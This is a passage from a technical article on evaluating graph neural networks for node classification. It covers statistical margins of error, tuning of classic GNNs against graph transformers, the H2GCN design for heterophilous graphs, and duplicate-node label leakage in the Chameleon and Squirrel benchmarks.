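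This reverses the usual order, mostly because the language model could already recognize a course page, whereas H2GCN had to learn to do so from at most 15 examples. In Ma and colleagues' experiments, H2GCN had a much larger training set and scored 82.2% on Cornell, slightly above the language model. Both datasets are also tiny and have other faults.

Results on larger datasets depend on labels in the same way. The table gives accuracies from Xu and Ding, with ogbn-products cut down to about 54,000 products.

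| Dataset | Language model, no labels | GCN, 3 per class | GCN, 5 per class | GCN, 10 per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 65.5 | 69.5 | 73.7 | 78.2 |
| Citeseer | 58.2 | 63.1 | 63.2 | 68.4 |
| Pubmed | 74.5 | 65.2 | 70.6 | 75.3 |
| ogbn-arxiv | 50.2 | 38.3 | 45.7 | 51.0 |
| ogbn-products | 75.5 | 59.2 | 68.3 | 69.7 |

With three labels per class, the language model beats the GCN on three of the five datasets and loses on Cora and Citeseer. With ten, it wins only on ogbn-products. *Exploring Graph Learning Tasks with Pure LLMs*, a benchmark study from July 2026, found that language models greatly outperform traditional graph models when labels are scarce, especially after training on graph tasks. The table suggests this doesn't hold for every dataset when the language model has had no such training. The study also raises the problem of data leakage. A language model may have seen the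 papers in a citation network during training, perhaps along with their subjects, in which case its score would partly reflect memory.

Text and edges can still complement each other where either does well alone. On Cora, Xu and Ding compared the predictions of the language model and a GCN for about 1,500 papers with strong links to labelled ones. The two models agreed on 978 papers and were right on 93% of those. Xu and Ding trained the language model further on such agreements and on disagreements in which the GNN was confident. With three labels per class, this raised its accuracy from 65.5% to 77.9% on Cora and from 74.5% to 87.1% on Pubmed. On Cornell, with H2GCN as the GNN, it rose from 79.8% to 84.7%, even though H2GCN alone was right less than half the time.

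## Tuning, data splits and small differences between models

On an easy dataset, good models get mostly the same nodes right. Suppose three quarters of the test nodes have neighbours that indicate their class so clearly that any reasonable model labels them correctly. If one model gets 28% of the remaining nodes right and another gets 36%, their overall accuracies are 82% and 84%, so an 8-point difference on the hard nodes becomes a 2-point difference overall. Tuning one model more thoroughly than the other, or choosing different training and test nodes, can also produce a difference that small.

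### The margin of error with 1,000 test nodes

The standard test sets of Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed have 1,000 papers each. If a model labels 82% of them correctly, and each paper counts as an independent draw, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.82 \times 0.18}{1000}} \approx 0.012$$

or 1.2 percentage points. The 95% interval runs from 79.6% to 84.4%. For the difference between two models tested on separate samples of this size, the standard error is 1.7 points, so a lead of less than about 3.4 points could easily be chance.

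Published gains are often smaller than that. Luo and colleagues collected earlier Cora scores for three classic GNNs and seven graph transformers, which are attention-based models that often let a node draw on distant nodes as well as its neighbours. All ten scores lie between 81.6% and 84.5%.

Models are usually tested on the same papers, though, which makes the comparison more precise. Only papers that one model gets right and the other gets wrong affect the difference in accuracy. If only model A is right on $b$ of the $n$ test papers and only model B is right on $c$, the difference is $(b-c)/n$, with a standard error of about $\sqrt{b+c}/n$. With 1,000 test papers, a one-point lead could come from 20 papers against 10, which gives a standard error of 0.55 points, or from 105 against 95, which gives 1.4. The lead is 1.8 standard errors in the first case and 0.7 in the second. Calculating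 this requires each model's predictions for individual papers, which a table of accuracies doesn't include.

Links between test papers can also increase the standard error, because a model that mislabels one paper is more likely to mislabel the papers it cites. (Correct and Smooth relies on this correlation.) If errors came in clusters of five papers with a correlation of 0.2 within each cluster, the variance would be 1 + 4 × 0.2 = 1.8 times as large, and the standard error of a single accuracy would rise from 1.2 to 1.6 points. The standard error also depends on what the score is meant to estimate. For accuracy on the 2,068 Cora papers outside the training and validation sets, it is 0.9 points without clustering, since the test set covers almost half of them. Cora is only one citation network, so none of these standard errors measure how much accuracy varies between citation networks.

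The "±" figures in results tables often measure the spread between training runs that start from different random weights on the same split, so they leave out the uncertainty from the choice of training and test nodes. According to *GraphNetz* (2026), a benchmarking framework, GNN papers report headline differences without confidence intervals, paired comparisons or corrections for testing many models at once. The framework provides these by default.

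### One hundred splits instead of one

By 2018, researchers had tested several new models only on the standard splits of Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed. In *Pitfalls of Graph Neural Network Evaluation*, Shchur, Mumme and colleagues (2018) ran the GCN, GAT, GraphSAGE and MoNet (which generalizes the GCN with learned filters) on these splits and then on one other random split of the same size. The table shows accuracies in percent. The GraphSAGE version used here takes the maximum over neighbours.

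| Model | Cora, standard | Cora, other | Citeseer, standard | Citeseer, other | Pubmed, standard | Pubmed, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 81.9 | **79.0** | 69.5 | **68.6** | **79.0** | 69.5 |
| GAT | **82.8** | 77.9 | **71.0** | 67.7 | 77.0 | 69.5 |
| MoNet | 82.2 | 77.9 | 70.0 | 66.8 | 77.7 | **70.7** |
| GraphSAGE | 77.4 | 74.5 | 67.0 | 63.1 | 76.6 | 70.3 |

The best-performing model changed with the split on all three datasets. On Pubmed, the GCN's accuracy fell by 9.5 points, more than the gap between the best and worst model on any one split. Pubmed has only 60 training papers, so a few unrepresentative ones can lower accuracy substantially.

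Shchur and colleagues ran their main experiment on eight datasets: the three citation networks, a larger version of Cora, and four graphs they introduced, two of co-authors and two of co-purchased products. On each dataset they drew 100 random splits, with 20 training and 30 validation nodes per class, and trained every model from 20 random starting points on each split. All GNNs had two layers and used the same optimizer, stopping rule and hyperparameter grid. They also tested an MLP, logistic regression and two forms of label propagation.

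On Cora, GAT averaged 81.8%, the GCN 81.5% and MoNet 81.3%, each with a standard deviation of 1.3 points. On five of the eight datasets, the second- and third-best models were within a point of the best. Across all datasets, the GCN had the highest average, at 99.4% of the best score on each split, while GAT averaged 95.9%.

That order also depends on the procedure. Occasional failed runs lower GAT's average. On Amazon-Photo, 138 of its 2,000 runs scored below 40%, although its median was close to those of the other GNNs. Shchur and colleagues also chose each model's settings by its average accuracy on Cora and Citeseer, then used them on the other six datasets. With those settings, the MLP scored only 44.9% on Amazon-Computers, 19 points below logistic regression, a simpler model. Tuning every model by the same procedure can therefore still leave some models poorly tuned for some datasets.

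Two models that use the same splits can be compared on each split, so that a hard split affects both. *Operational Feature Fingerprints of Graph Datasets via a White-Box Signal-Subspace Probe* (2026) compares a new classifier with its strongest competitor this way. On Cornell, the new classifier led by an average of 3.0 points over ten splits, but the differences on individual splits ranged from −10.8 to +18.9 points. These differences are consistent with a test set of 37 web pages, in which each page is worth 2.7 points. The new classifier won seven of the ten splits. If each split were a coin toss, it would have a 17% chance of winning at least seven.

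Small differences can also be consistent. In *What Does Graph Self-Supervision Add to Node Classification?* (2026), a transformer led on all ten splits of Minesweeper, although its lead was only 0.28 to 0.67 points of ROC AUC. On Coauthor-CS and WikiCS, near-zero differences changed sign from split to split. Winning on all ten splits is weaker evidence than it seems, because random splits of one graph reuse many of the same nodes.

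### Three classic GNNs, retuned

By 2024, graph transformers appeared from published results to have overtaken older GNNs at node classification. Luo and colleagues retuned three of the older models, GCN, GraphSAGE and GAT, on 18 datasets to test whether worse settings explained the gap. Eight datasets were small or medium homophilous graphs, six were heterophilous, and four were large graphs with up to 2.4 million nodes.

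The search used the options that the developers of Polynormer, one of the transformers, had used for their own model:

- **Learning rate:** 0.001, 0.005 or 0.01.
- **Width:** 64, 256 or 512 hidden units.
- **Dropout:** 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7. This is the share of values that training randomly sets to zero, which discourages memorization.
- **Depth:** 1 to 10 layers, with 12, 15 and 20 as further options on heterophilous graphs.
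- **Normalization:** none or one of two methods that rescale the values inside the network.
- **Residual connections:** on or off.

Without the extra depths, the search space has 2,160 combinations of settings. A few final models use learning rates outside the list, such as 0.0005 on ogbn-arxiv. Luo and colleagues chose settings on the validation set and averaged five runs with different starting weights. They also retrained seven transformers with the same search space, plus the settings specific to each.

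On Cora, tuning raised the GCN's score from the published 81.6%, the lowest of the ten models, to 85.1%, the highest. The best retrained transformer, SGFormer, scored 84.8%. The seven transformers gained only 0.2 points on average, probably because their developers had already tuned them well.

A classic GNN ranked first on 17 of the 18 datasets. The exception was Roman-Empire, where Polynormer scored 92.7% and the best classic model, the GCN, scored 91.3%. But 11 of the 17 wins were by less than half a point, and only three, on Squirrel, Chameleon and the protein graph ogbn-proteins, were by more than one point. On Cora, the GCN beat SGFormer by 0.28 points, or about three papers in the test set, which is less than the standard error of 0.48 points from the random starting weights alone. These results are good evidence that the transformers' earlier lead came from weak baselines, but they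 don't establish that classic GNNs are better.

The same thing has happened in predicting the properties of whole molecules. On one dataset, published errors were about 0.12 for message-passing models and below 0.09 for many transformers. Bechler-Speicher, Finkelshtein and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, retuned a 20-layer message-passing model on this dataset and, with added structural features, got an error of 0.0898.

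### What the tuning changed

With all the options switched on, a GCN layer in this study is

$$H^{(l+1)} = \text{Dropout}\left(\sigma\left(\text{Norm}\left(H^{(l)} W_r^{(l)} + \hat{A} H^{(l)} W^{(l)}\right)\right)\right)$$

The residual connection is the term $H^{(l)} W_r^{(l)}$, which passes on each node's own vector with separate weights. Luo and colleagues removed one component at a time from the tuned models. These are their results for the GCN on some of the datasets. The Minesweeper values are ROC AUC, the others are accuracies, and a dash means the tuned model didn't use the component.

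| Dataset | Published GCN | Tuned GCN | No normalization | No dropout | No residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 81.6 | 85.1 | – | 83.5 | – |
| Amazon-Computers | 89.7 | 94.0 | 92.6 | 93.8 | – |
| Amazon-Ratings | 48.7 | 53.8 | 53.7 | 51.4 | 51.1 |
| Roman-Empire | 73.7 | 91.3 | 90.5 | 85.1 | 74.8 |
| Minesweeper | 89.8 | 97.9 | 96.9 | 94.3 | 86.5 |
| ogbn-arxiv | 71.7 | 73.5 | 71.5 | 72.1 | 72.9 |
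| pokec | 75.5 | 86.3 | 85.2 | 84.5 | 79.6 |

Dropout helped on every dataset. Normalization mattered most on large graphs. Without it, GraphSAGE and GAT each lost almost 5 points on ogbn-proteins. Models did best with two to six layers on homophilous graphs, but on heterophilous graphs accuracy kept improving up to about ten layers. The tuned GCN has nine layers on Roman-Empire and twelve on Minesweeper.

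On Roman-Empire, 16.4 of the GCN's 17.6 points of improvement disappear without the residual connection, so most of the gain depends on a change to the architecture rather than ordinary tuning. The connection lets a GCN treat a node differently from its neighbours, as GraphSAGE does by design, and the tuned GraphSAGE doesn't use residual connections on this dataset. The improvement on Cora is closer to ordinary tuning, because the model there uses neither residual connections nor normalization.

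In *Rethinking Graph Transformer Architecture Design for Node Classification*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2024) compared a plain graph transformer with a two-layer GAT, using the same fixed settings for both. The transformer did worse on 8 of 12 datasets. When they replaced its attention over all nodes with a GAT layer and kept the rest, it usually improved and beat GAT on most datasets. Using fixed settings saves compute but may favor one model. Still, like the ablations, the result suggests that ordinary transformer components, such as residual connections, help more than attention to distant nodes.

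### Can tuning overfit the validation set?

Someone who tries hundreds of settings on a small validation set may pick one that fits those nodes by luck. The standard split of Cora has 140 training labels and 500 validation labels, so more labels are available for choosing the settings than for training the weights.

Li, Ding and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Setting of Semi-supervised Learning on Graphs*, tested how much models gain from this. They tuned five GNNs on Cora with different numbers of validation papers. Going from 100 to 500 papers raised test accuracy by up to 1 to 3 points, as much as many published improvements. They then took the idea to an absurd extreme with a procedure called ValidUtil:

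1. Add one setting for each validation paper, a guess at its class.
2. Train the model on the real training labels and the guessed ones.
3. For one paper at a time, try every class and keep the guess that gives the highest validation accuracy.
4. Train the final model with the chosen guesses.

A model that can memorize its training labels usually does best on a paper when the guessed label for that paper is right, so the search recovers most of the true validation labels. With this trick, a GCN scored 85.8% on Cora, above the best published model of the time. The trick follows the usual rules because it uses the validation labels only to choose settings.

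Luo and colleagues' tuned GCN comes within a point of that score, but an ordinary search can't copy labels in this way. Choosing among 2,160 combinations of settings conveys at most 11 bits about the validation labels, or 20 if the search also picks the best of 500 training epochs. The labels of 500 papers in seven classes contain up to 1,400 bits. The search has to find settings that work for many papers at once, and those settings are likely to work on the test papers too.

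Overfitting the validation set also would not explain the GCN's gain. It inflates validation accuracy, but the 85.1% is test accuracy, which would suffer if the chosen settings had done well on the validation set only by chance. *Unleash Graph Neural Networks from Heavy Tuning* (2024) reports an example in which, of the models selected by three search methods, the one from the most exhaustive search had the highest validation accuracy and the lowest test accuracy.

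Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, reanalysed tuning runs from seven large studies outside graph learning to see how often this happens. They counted only runs in which tuning had improved test performance at some point. In about 60% of these, the final choice was as good on test data as any earlier choice. In about 10%, later choices had reversed the whole improvement. The problem was worse with small datasets, so it is a reasonable concern for Cora.

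A more serious possibility is that researchers tune on the test set, either directly or by keeping whatever scores well on a split in common use since 2016. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026) measures the effect using 36,000 trained image and language models. Tuning on the test set inflated scores, but usually by less than the variation between splits, and the ranking of the models hardly changed when all of them were tuned this way. The study tried only 30 settings per run and did not include graph data, so the effect could be larger for node classification.

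The remaining objection is that a GCN that needs 500 extra labels to find its settings is not really learning from 140. *From Cluster Assumption to Graph Convolution* (2023) moved the validation papers into the training set and found that the GCN's accuracy on Cora fell by 11.3 points to 70.2%, while label propagation gained 3.5 points. The fall probably overstates how much a GCN depends on separate validation labels, because the study either used default settings or chose them by accuracy on the labels the model had trained on. Li and colleagues' GCN reached 85.8% by training on nearly the same labels. They propose giving each model a single pool of labels, from which each can set aside any number for tuning. Luo and colleagues' comparison is fair in this respect, because the transformers used the same validation labels and had more settings to fit to them.

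### Re-runs in 2026

Zaz, Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues (2026) reran the three classic GNNs in *Graph Transductive Sharpening*, using code based on Luo and colleagues' release. Each cell shows the 2024 accuracy, then the 2026 accuracy.

| Dataset | GCN | GraphSAGE | GAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 85.1 → 84.5 | 83.9 → 83.6 | 84.5 → 82.4 |
| Citeseer | 73.1 → 72.7 | 72.3 → 69.6 | 72.2 → 71.9 |
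| Pubmed | 81.1 → 80.7 | 79.7 → 77.9 | 80.3 → 79.8 |
| Amazon-Computers | 94.0 → 94.1 | 93.3 → 93.3 | 94.1 → 94.0 |
| Roman-Empire | 91.3 → 91.2 | 91.1 → 90.5 | 90.6 → 90.5 |

The scores are almost the same on the two larger training sets, but all nine scores on the citation networks are lower, by up to 2.7 points. Rubio-Madrigal and Burkholz also got a slightly lower score for the tuned GCN on Cora, 84.4%. Both re-run scores are below the 84.8% that Luo and colleagues reported for SGFormer, so the GCN's first place on Cora is uncertain, though SGFormer might do worse in a re-run too. The broader finding that a tuned GCN roughly matches the transformers there still holds.

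The size of the GCN's gain on Cora is less certain. Zaz and colleagues used one fixed random split for each citation network. If the code did the same in 2024, part of the rise from 81.6% to 85.1% could come from an easier split. This wouldn't affect the comparison with the retrained transformers.

Zaz and colleagues also changed the training objective so that it rewards confident predictions on unlabelled nodes and penalizes overconfidence on labelled ones. On Citeseer, this raised GraphSAGE from 69.6% to 75.0% and the GCN from 72.7% to 75.2%. The gap between them shrank from 3.1 points to 0.2, with no change to either architecture.

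### What homophily explains and what tuning explains

Homophily helps explain why scores on Cora are so close together. Poor tuning can misrank models on any kind of graph, but in Luo and colleagues' results it had a larger effect where homophily was low. Retuning raised the GCN's score by an average of 2.8 points across the eight small and medium homophilous graphs and 7.5 points across the six heterophilous ones. On Roman-Empire, the published scores for the GCN and Polynormer were nearly 19 points apart, too large a gap to attribute to chance, but most of it disappeared when the GCN was given a residual connection and better settings.

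The tuned classic models also beat five heterophily-specific models (GNNs designed for graphs with low homophily) on all six heterophilous datasets. This comparison is less fair than the one with transformers, because Luo and colleagues took the five models' scores from earlier papers instead of retraining the models. H2GCN's score of 60.1% on Roman-Empire may understate what it can do as much as 73.7% did for the GCN.

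Later results are consistent with the comparison between GNNs and transformers. In Ritzert's collection of published scores, as of October 2026, message-passing GNNs lead on node-level tasks, while graph transformers rank first slightly more often on whole-graph classification. The collection also shows that outdated baselines are still common. More random splits would not correct them, since a badly tuned model is badly tuned on every split. *Not All Nodes Are Created Equal* (2026) proposes balancing splits by local homophily to make scores more stable, but this would not correct such baselines either.

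## The first low-homophily datasets and their faults

Testing GNNs on graphs with little homophily is one way to find out how much they depend on it. In 2020, Pei and colleagues assembled six such graphs to test a model called Geom-GCN: Cornell, Texas, Wisconsin, Actor, Chameleon and Squirrel. Most later papers on heterophily-specific models used the same six. Five of the graphs have faults serious enough to distort comparisons between models.

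### Six graphs from three sources

Lim, Hohne and colleagues (2021), in *Large Scale Learning on Non-Homophilous Graphs*, give these figures for the six graphs, each of which has five classes:

| Dataset | Nodes | Edges | What the nodes are | Edge homophily |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cornell | 183 | 295 | university web pages | 0.30 |
| Texas | 183 | 309 | university web pages | 0.11 |
| Wisconsin | 251 | 499 | university web pages | 0.21 |
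| Actor | 7,600 | 29,926 | actors | 0.22 |
| Chameleon | 2,277 | 36,101 | Wikipedia articles | 0.23 |
| Squirrel | 5,201 | 216,933 | Wikipedia articles | 0.22 |

The university graphs come from WebKB, an older collection of pages labelled as student, faculty, staff, course or project pages. In Actor, an edge joins two actors who appear on the same Wikipedia page. Chameleon and Squirrel contain Wikipedia articles on those topics, with links as edges and the presence of certain nouns as features. Their creators wanted models to predict an article's average monthly traffic. Pei and colleagues turned this into a classification task by sorting the articles into five traffic bands of similar size.

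With five equal classes, random wiring would make 20% of edges link articles of the same class. The shares in Chameleon and Squirrel are barely above that.

### The three ideas behind H2GCN

In the same year, Zhu and colleagues argued that the popularity of Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed had hidden the limits of GNNs that rely on homophily. They identified three design ideas in existing models that should help when homophily is low, and combined them in a model called H2GCN.

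The first idea is to keep a node's own vector separate from those of its neighbours. Suppose there are two classes, each node's only feature is its class, and a typical node has one neighbour of its own class and three of the other. A classifier that sees only the neighbours can learn that a node belongs to whichever class is rarer among them. A GCN also counts the node itself, which narrows the split from one to three to two to three. If one of the three unlike neighbours were instead of the node's own class, the GCN's count would be three to two and the rule would give the wrong answer, whereas the neighbours alone would be tied.

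Zhu and colleagues proved a general version of this. With $C$ equally common classes and $d$ neighbours per node, a layer that adds the node to its neighbours tolerates fewer unusual neighbours than one that leaves it out whenever

$$h < \frac{2d + 1 - C}{2Cd}$$

The limit is 0.44 in the example, and it approaches $1/C$ as the number of neighbours grows. The proof assumes that features directly encode the class, which real features don't.

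The second idea is to look directly at nodes two steps away. In a dating network where 10% of links join people of the same gender, a person's dates mostly have the other gender, but 82% of those dates' other dates have the person's own gender. In general, if unlike neighbours are spread evenly over the other classes, a node two steps away shares the starting node's class with probability

$$h^2 + \frac{(1-h)^2}{C-1}$$

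Zhu and colleagues proved that no class is more likely two hops from a node than the node's own class, but this guarantee is weak when there are many classes. With five classes and $h = 0.1$, a node two hops away has a 21.3% chance of being in the same class and a 19.7% chance of being in each of the others.

The third idea is to give the classifier the output of every layer, not just the last. When homophily is low, the labels contain more of the high-frequency signals that averaging weakens, so earlier layers may hold information that the last one has lost.

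H2GCN puts the three ideas together as follows, where $\|$ joins two vectors end to end:

$$r_v^{(k)} = \text{avg}_{N_1(v)}\, r^{(k-1)} \;\|\; \text{avg}_{N_2(v)}\, r^{(k-1)}, \qquad r_v = r_v^{(0)} \,\|\, r_v^{(1)} \,\|\, \dots \,\|\, r_v^{(K)}$$

$r_v^{(0)}$ is a learned 64-number summary of the node's own features. $N_1(v)$ and $N_2(v)$ are the nodes exactly one and two steps away, and the averages use degree-based weights like the GCN's. As in SGC, the averaging rounds use no learned weights or nonlinear functions. Each round doubles the vector's length, so with two rounds the final linear classifier receives 64 + 128 + 256 = 448 numbers per node.

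### GCN and MLP as homophily falls

The synthetic version of Cora from the same paper has 1,490 nodes in five equal classes, with features copied from real Cora papers. These are the accuracies at different levels of edge homophily, with the two-round version of H2GCN:

| Model | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 33.7 | 37.1 | 42.8 | 51.1 | 56.9 | 66.2 | 84.5 |
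| MLP | 72.8 | 74.9 | 74.1 | 73.8 | 73.3 | 74.8 | 71.7 |
| GraphSAGE | 76.0 | 72.9 | 70.6 | 71.8 | 72.0 | 76.6 | 85.1 |
| H2GCN | 77.9 | 76.9 | 74.3 | 74.4 | 76.3 | 79.6 | 88.3 |

The MLP's accuracy hardly changes with homophily. The GCN is 13 points more accurate than the MLP at a homophily of 0.7 but almost 9 points less accurate at 0.5, even though half the edges still connect nodes of the same class, well above the 20% expected by chance.

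The homophily level at which the GCN overtakes the MLP depends on the graph. On a second synthetic graph, with ten classes and features from ogbn-products, the GCN trailed the MLP by 4 points at a homophily of 0.3 and led by 8 at 0.4. Nodes in this graph have about twelve neighbours on average, compared with four in the first, so averaging over neighbours removes more noise.

H2GCN ties with the MLP at a homophily of 0.2, where edges carry no information about class if the mismatches are evenly spread. At zero homophily, it is 5 points ahead because a node's neighbours never share its class, which helps to rule classes out.

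The GCN's performance can also recover as homophily falls to very low levels. On Luan and colleagues' synthetic graphs, which have five classes, it performed worst at a homophily between 0.1 and 0.2. They explain this by calculating that the worst case is 0.14, where a node has two neighbours of its own class and three of each other class. Once the GCN adds the node itself, every class appears three times, so the average doesn't help identify the node's class. With four neighbours per node, as in synthetic Cora, the same formula gives a worst case of zero, which is where the GCN scored lowest. The formula fits the products-based graph less well, because the GCN did worse there at 0.1 than at zero.

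Zhu and colleagues also removed parts of H2GCN to see which idea mattered most. On the products-based graph at a homophily of 0.3, a version with only direct neighbours scored 52.5% when it mixed the node's own vector with theirs and 77.3% when it kept them separate. Adding the nodes two steps away raised this to 81.1%, and a second round raised it to 82.8%. Most of the gain came from keeping the node's own vector separate, which GraphSAGE already did.

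### H2GCN on the real graphs

These are the results on the six real graphs:

| Dataset | GCN | GraphSAGE | MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | 59.5 | 82.4 | 81.9 |
| Wisconsin | 59.8 | 81.2 | 85.3 |
| Cornell | 57.0 | 76.0 | 81.1 |
| Actor | 30.3 | 34.2 | 35.8 |
| Squirrel | 36.9 | 41.6 | 29.7 |
| Chameleon | 59.8 | 58.7 | 46.4 |

The two-round H2GCN had an average rank of 4.0 among twelve models on these graphs, compared with 9.8 for the GCN, and an average rank of 2.0 on Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed. But on Texas, Wisconsin and Actor it scored within a point of the MLP. On those three graphs it avoids the GCN's losses, but there is little sign that it gains anything from the edges.

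The GCN beats the MLP by 7 points on Squirrel and 13 on Chameleon, but loses by more than 5 on Actor, which has almost the same edge homophily. Low homophily alone can't explain both results.

### Too few web pages

The university graphs are very small, and most of their pages belong to a few classes. Platonov, Diskin and colleagues (2023), in *A Critical Look at the Evaluation of GNNs under Heterophily*, list these class sizes:

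| Dataset | Pages per class, largest first | Share of largest class |
|---|---|---|
| Texas | 101, 33, 30, 18, 1 | 55% |
| Cornell | 82, 38, 30, 17, 16 | 45% |
| Wisconsin | 118, 70, 32, 21, 10 | 47% |

One class in the Texas dataset has only one page. If that page is in the training set, the class is never tested, and if it is in the test set, models have no labeled example of the class to learn from.

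Papers report plain accuracy on these graphs even though the classes differ greatly in size. Giving every page in Texas the most common label would yield about 55% accuracy, only 4 points below the GCN. A model that never recognized Wisconsin's smallest class would lose at most 4 points of accuracy, but up to 20 points on a score that weights the five classes equally.

Each of Pei and colleagues' ten splits puts about a fifth of the pages in the test set, which is 37 pages for Cornell and for Texas. Zhu and colleagues report that the released splits are 48% training, 32% validation and 20% test, although the Geom-GCN paper gives 60%, 20% and 20%. In Zhu and colleagues' results, standard deviations across splits range from 3 to 9 points on the three university graphs. With that much variation, the results can't rank H2GCN against an MLP that scores within a point of it. The GCN's deficit of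 22 to 26 points is too large to blame on the splits, but the three graphs are tiny and come from the same collection, so they amount to little more than one test.

### Duplicate articles in Chameleon and Squirrel

Chameleon and Squirrel are larger, but Platonov and colleagues found a worse problem in them. Many articles have exactly the same monthly traffic and neighbours. In Squirrel, one group of 48 nodes has a traffic value of 370,193 and the same 15 neighbours. In Chameleon, 92 nodes share a value of 14,480 and the same 18 neighbours.

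Two articles might well link to the same pages, but large groups of them are very unlikely to have equal traffic by chance, because traffic in these datasets is a whole number between 0 and about 850,000. Platonov and colleagues call such nodes duplicates, although their features can differ. Duplicates have only outgoing links, but almost every group also has one matching node with some incoming links. Platonov and colleagues suspect that this node is the real article and the rest are errors.

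By their count, 2,978 of Squirrel's 5,201 nodes and 1,387 of Chameleon's 2,277 are duplicates, or 57% and 61%.

Duplicates leak test labels because random splits scatter each group over the training, validation and test sets. In the group of 48 duplicates in Squirrel, about 23 nodes would land in the training set and 10 in the test set. All 48 have the same traffic and therefore the same class, so a model can label each of those 10 by finding a training node with the same neighbours and copying its label. Even in a group of six, a test node has about a 96% chance of having at least one duplicate in the training set.

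Message passing makes this matching easy. Nodes with the same neighbours get the same neighbour average, whatever their own features are. Maurya, Liu and Murata (2021), in *Simplifying approach to Node Classification in Graph Neural Networks*, had unknowingly measured the effect. They trained a small network on one kind of input at a time:

| Input | Chameleon | Squirrel |
|---|---|---|
| The node's own features | 46.1 | 30.2 |
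| Average over its neighbours | 77.7 | 73.2 |
| Average over its neighbours and itself | 71.2 | 63.8 |

Maurya and colleagues concluded that the two graphs were very good examples of heterophily, in which neighbours' features are informative but a node's own features are not. Duplicates are a simpler explanation, and they also account for the lower scores in the last row, because adding a node's own features makes the averages of duplicates differ again.

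In 2020, Zhu and colleagues had already listed the many nodes with shared neighbours among the datasets' limitations, but they didn't connect this with leaked labels.

### Rankings before and after filtering

Platonov and colleagues removed every node that had no incoming edges and had the same traffic and outgoing edges as another node. They then compared 17 models on the original and filtered graphs. The table shows some of the accuracies, with each model's rank in brackets.

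| Model | Squirrel, original | Squirrel, filtered | Chameleon, original | Chameleon, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FSGNN | 68.9 (1) | 35.9 (10) | 77.9 (1) | 40.6 (4) |
| GloGNN | 61.2 (3) | 35.1 (14) | 70.0 (3) | 25.9 (17) |
| FAGCN | 47.6 (4) | 41.1 (1) | 64.2 (5) | 41.9 (1) |
| JacobiConv | 46.2 (5) | 29.7 (17) | 68.3 (4) | 39.0 (10) |
| GCN | 39.1 (6) | 39.5 (2) | 50.2 (10) | 40.9 (3) |
| GPR-GNN | 33.4 (13) | 39.0 (3) | 47.3 (14) | 39.9 (6) |
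| H2GCN | 29.5 (17) | 35.1 (15) | 46.3 (15) | 26.8 (16) |

FSGNN, Maurya and colleagues' model, takes averages over neighbours at several distances as separate inputs and learns how much to use each. When the duplicates are removed, it falls from first place on both graphs to 10th on Squirrel and 4th on Chameleon. FAGCN, which learns how far to smooth or sharpen the differences between neighbours, rises to first on both. If FSGNN was as accurate on Squirrel's other nodes as on the filtered graph, it must have labelled about 94% of the duplicates correctly to reach 68.9% accuracy on the original graph.

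The model in second place on both original graphs gives the clearest evidence of how the leak works. It adds a list of each node's links to the input of an ordinary feature-only network. The list raised accuracy from 33.9% to 65.5% on the original Squirrel graph, but by less than 2 percentage points on the filtered one.

Platonov and colleagues also measured GraphSAGE's accuracy separately on the two kinds of node. It scored 51.7% on duplicates and 34.7% on other nodes in Squirrel, and 74.9% and 46.2% in Chameleon. (These figures imply an overall accuracy of 44% on Squirrel, but the paper's main comparison gives GraphSAGE 35.8%, so the setups probably differed.)

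The former leaders fell much too far for chance to explain, but the new ranking is less reliable. On filtered Chameleon, the accuracies of 12 of the 17 models are within 3.3 points of each other, and a test set has only about 178 nodes, so a single accuracy has a standard error of nearly 4 points.

Filtering also changed the class sizes, because duplicates were more common in some traffic bands than in others. Each class has about 20% of the nodes in the original Squirrel, but the largest has 34% (756 of 2,223) in the filtered version. Always guessing that class would score about 34%, close to H2GCN's 35.1% and above JacobiConv's 29.7%. This may be why several models, including H2GCN, score higher on Squirrel after filtering. On Chameleon, where the largest class has 27% of the filtered nodes, H2GCN and GloGNN score slightly below that share. Models can no longer raise their scores by copying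 from duplicates in the filtered graphs, but most learn little from these graphs.

### The original splits in 2026

The original versions remain in use. Banihashem, JafariRaviz and colleagues used them for the main table of *Efficient Dynamic Algorithms for Graph Neural Networks with Non-Linear Propagation* (September 2026), but acknowledged the leak and put results for the filtered graphs in an appendix. Their method repeatedly averages features over the graph, applies a fixed nonlinear function each time, and then trains a classifier on the result. The table compares it with a version without the nonlinear function and with three GNNs, including ACM-GCN and GREAD. ACM-GCN, from Luan and colleagues, combines smoothed features with the differences between neighbours, and GREAD is a 2023 model.

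| Model | Chameleon, original | Chameleon, filtered | Squirrel, original | Squirrel, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 42.9 | 35.6 | 30.1 | 34.8 |
| ACM-GCN | 67.3 | 38.9 | 54.1 | 35.9 |
| GREAD | 70.5 | 44.0 | 58.2 | 41.0 |
| Their method, linear | 55.1 | 41.1 | 41.7 | 40.4 |
| Their method, best nonlinear | 56.2 | 45.4 | 41.8 | 44.6 |

The new method trails GREAD by 14 and 16 points on the two original graphs but leads it by 1.4 and 3.6 points on the filtered versions. Even its linear version, which trails ACM-GCN by 12 points on both original graphs, beats it on the filtered ones. A reader who saw only the main table would conclude that the method does poorly on this kind of graph.

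The lead over GREAD is less certain than the reversal. Banihashem and colleagues tried more than 20 nonlinear functions and reported those with the best test accuracy on at least one dataset, which slightly favours their method. On Chameleon, both models have standard errors of about one point, so the 1.4-point lead could be due to chance.

### Larger graphs and LINKX

In 2021, two years before anyone discovered the duplicates, Lim and colleagues tried to replace the six graphs because they considered them too small and too narrow in subject. They collected seven much larger graphs, with up to 2.9 million nodes and 303 million edges, and tested a range of models on them. The scores below are accuracies, except on genius, where they are ROC AUC.

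| Dataset | Nodes | What to predict | MLP | GCN | LINK | LINKX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penn94 | 41,554 | user's gender | 73.6 | 82.5 | 80.8 | 84.7 |
| pokec | 1,632,803 | user's gender | 62.4 | 75.5 | 80.5 | 82.0 |
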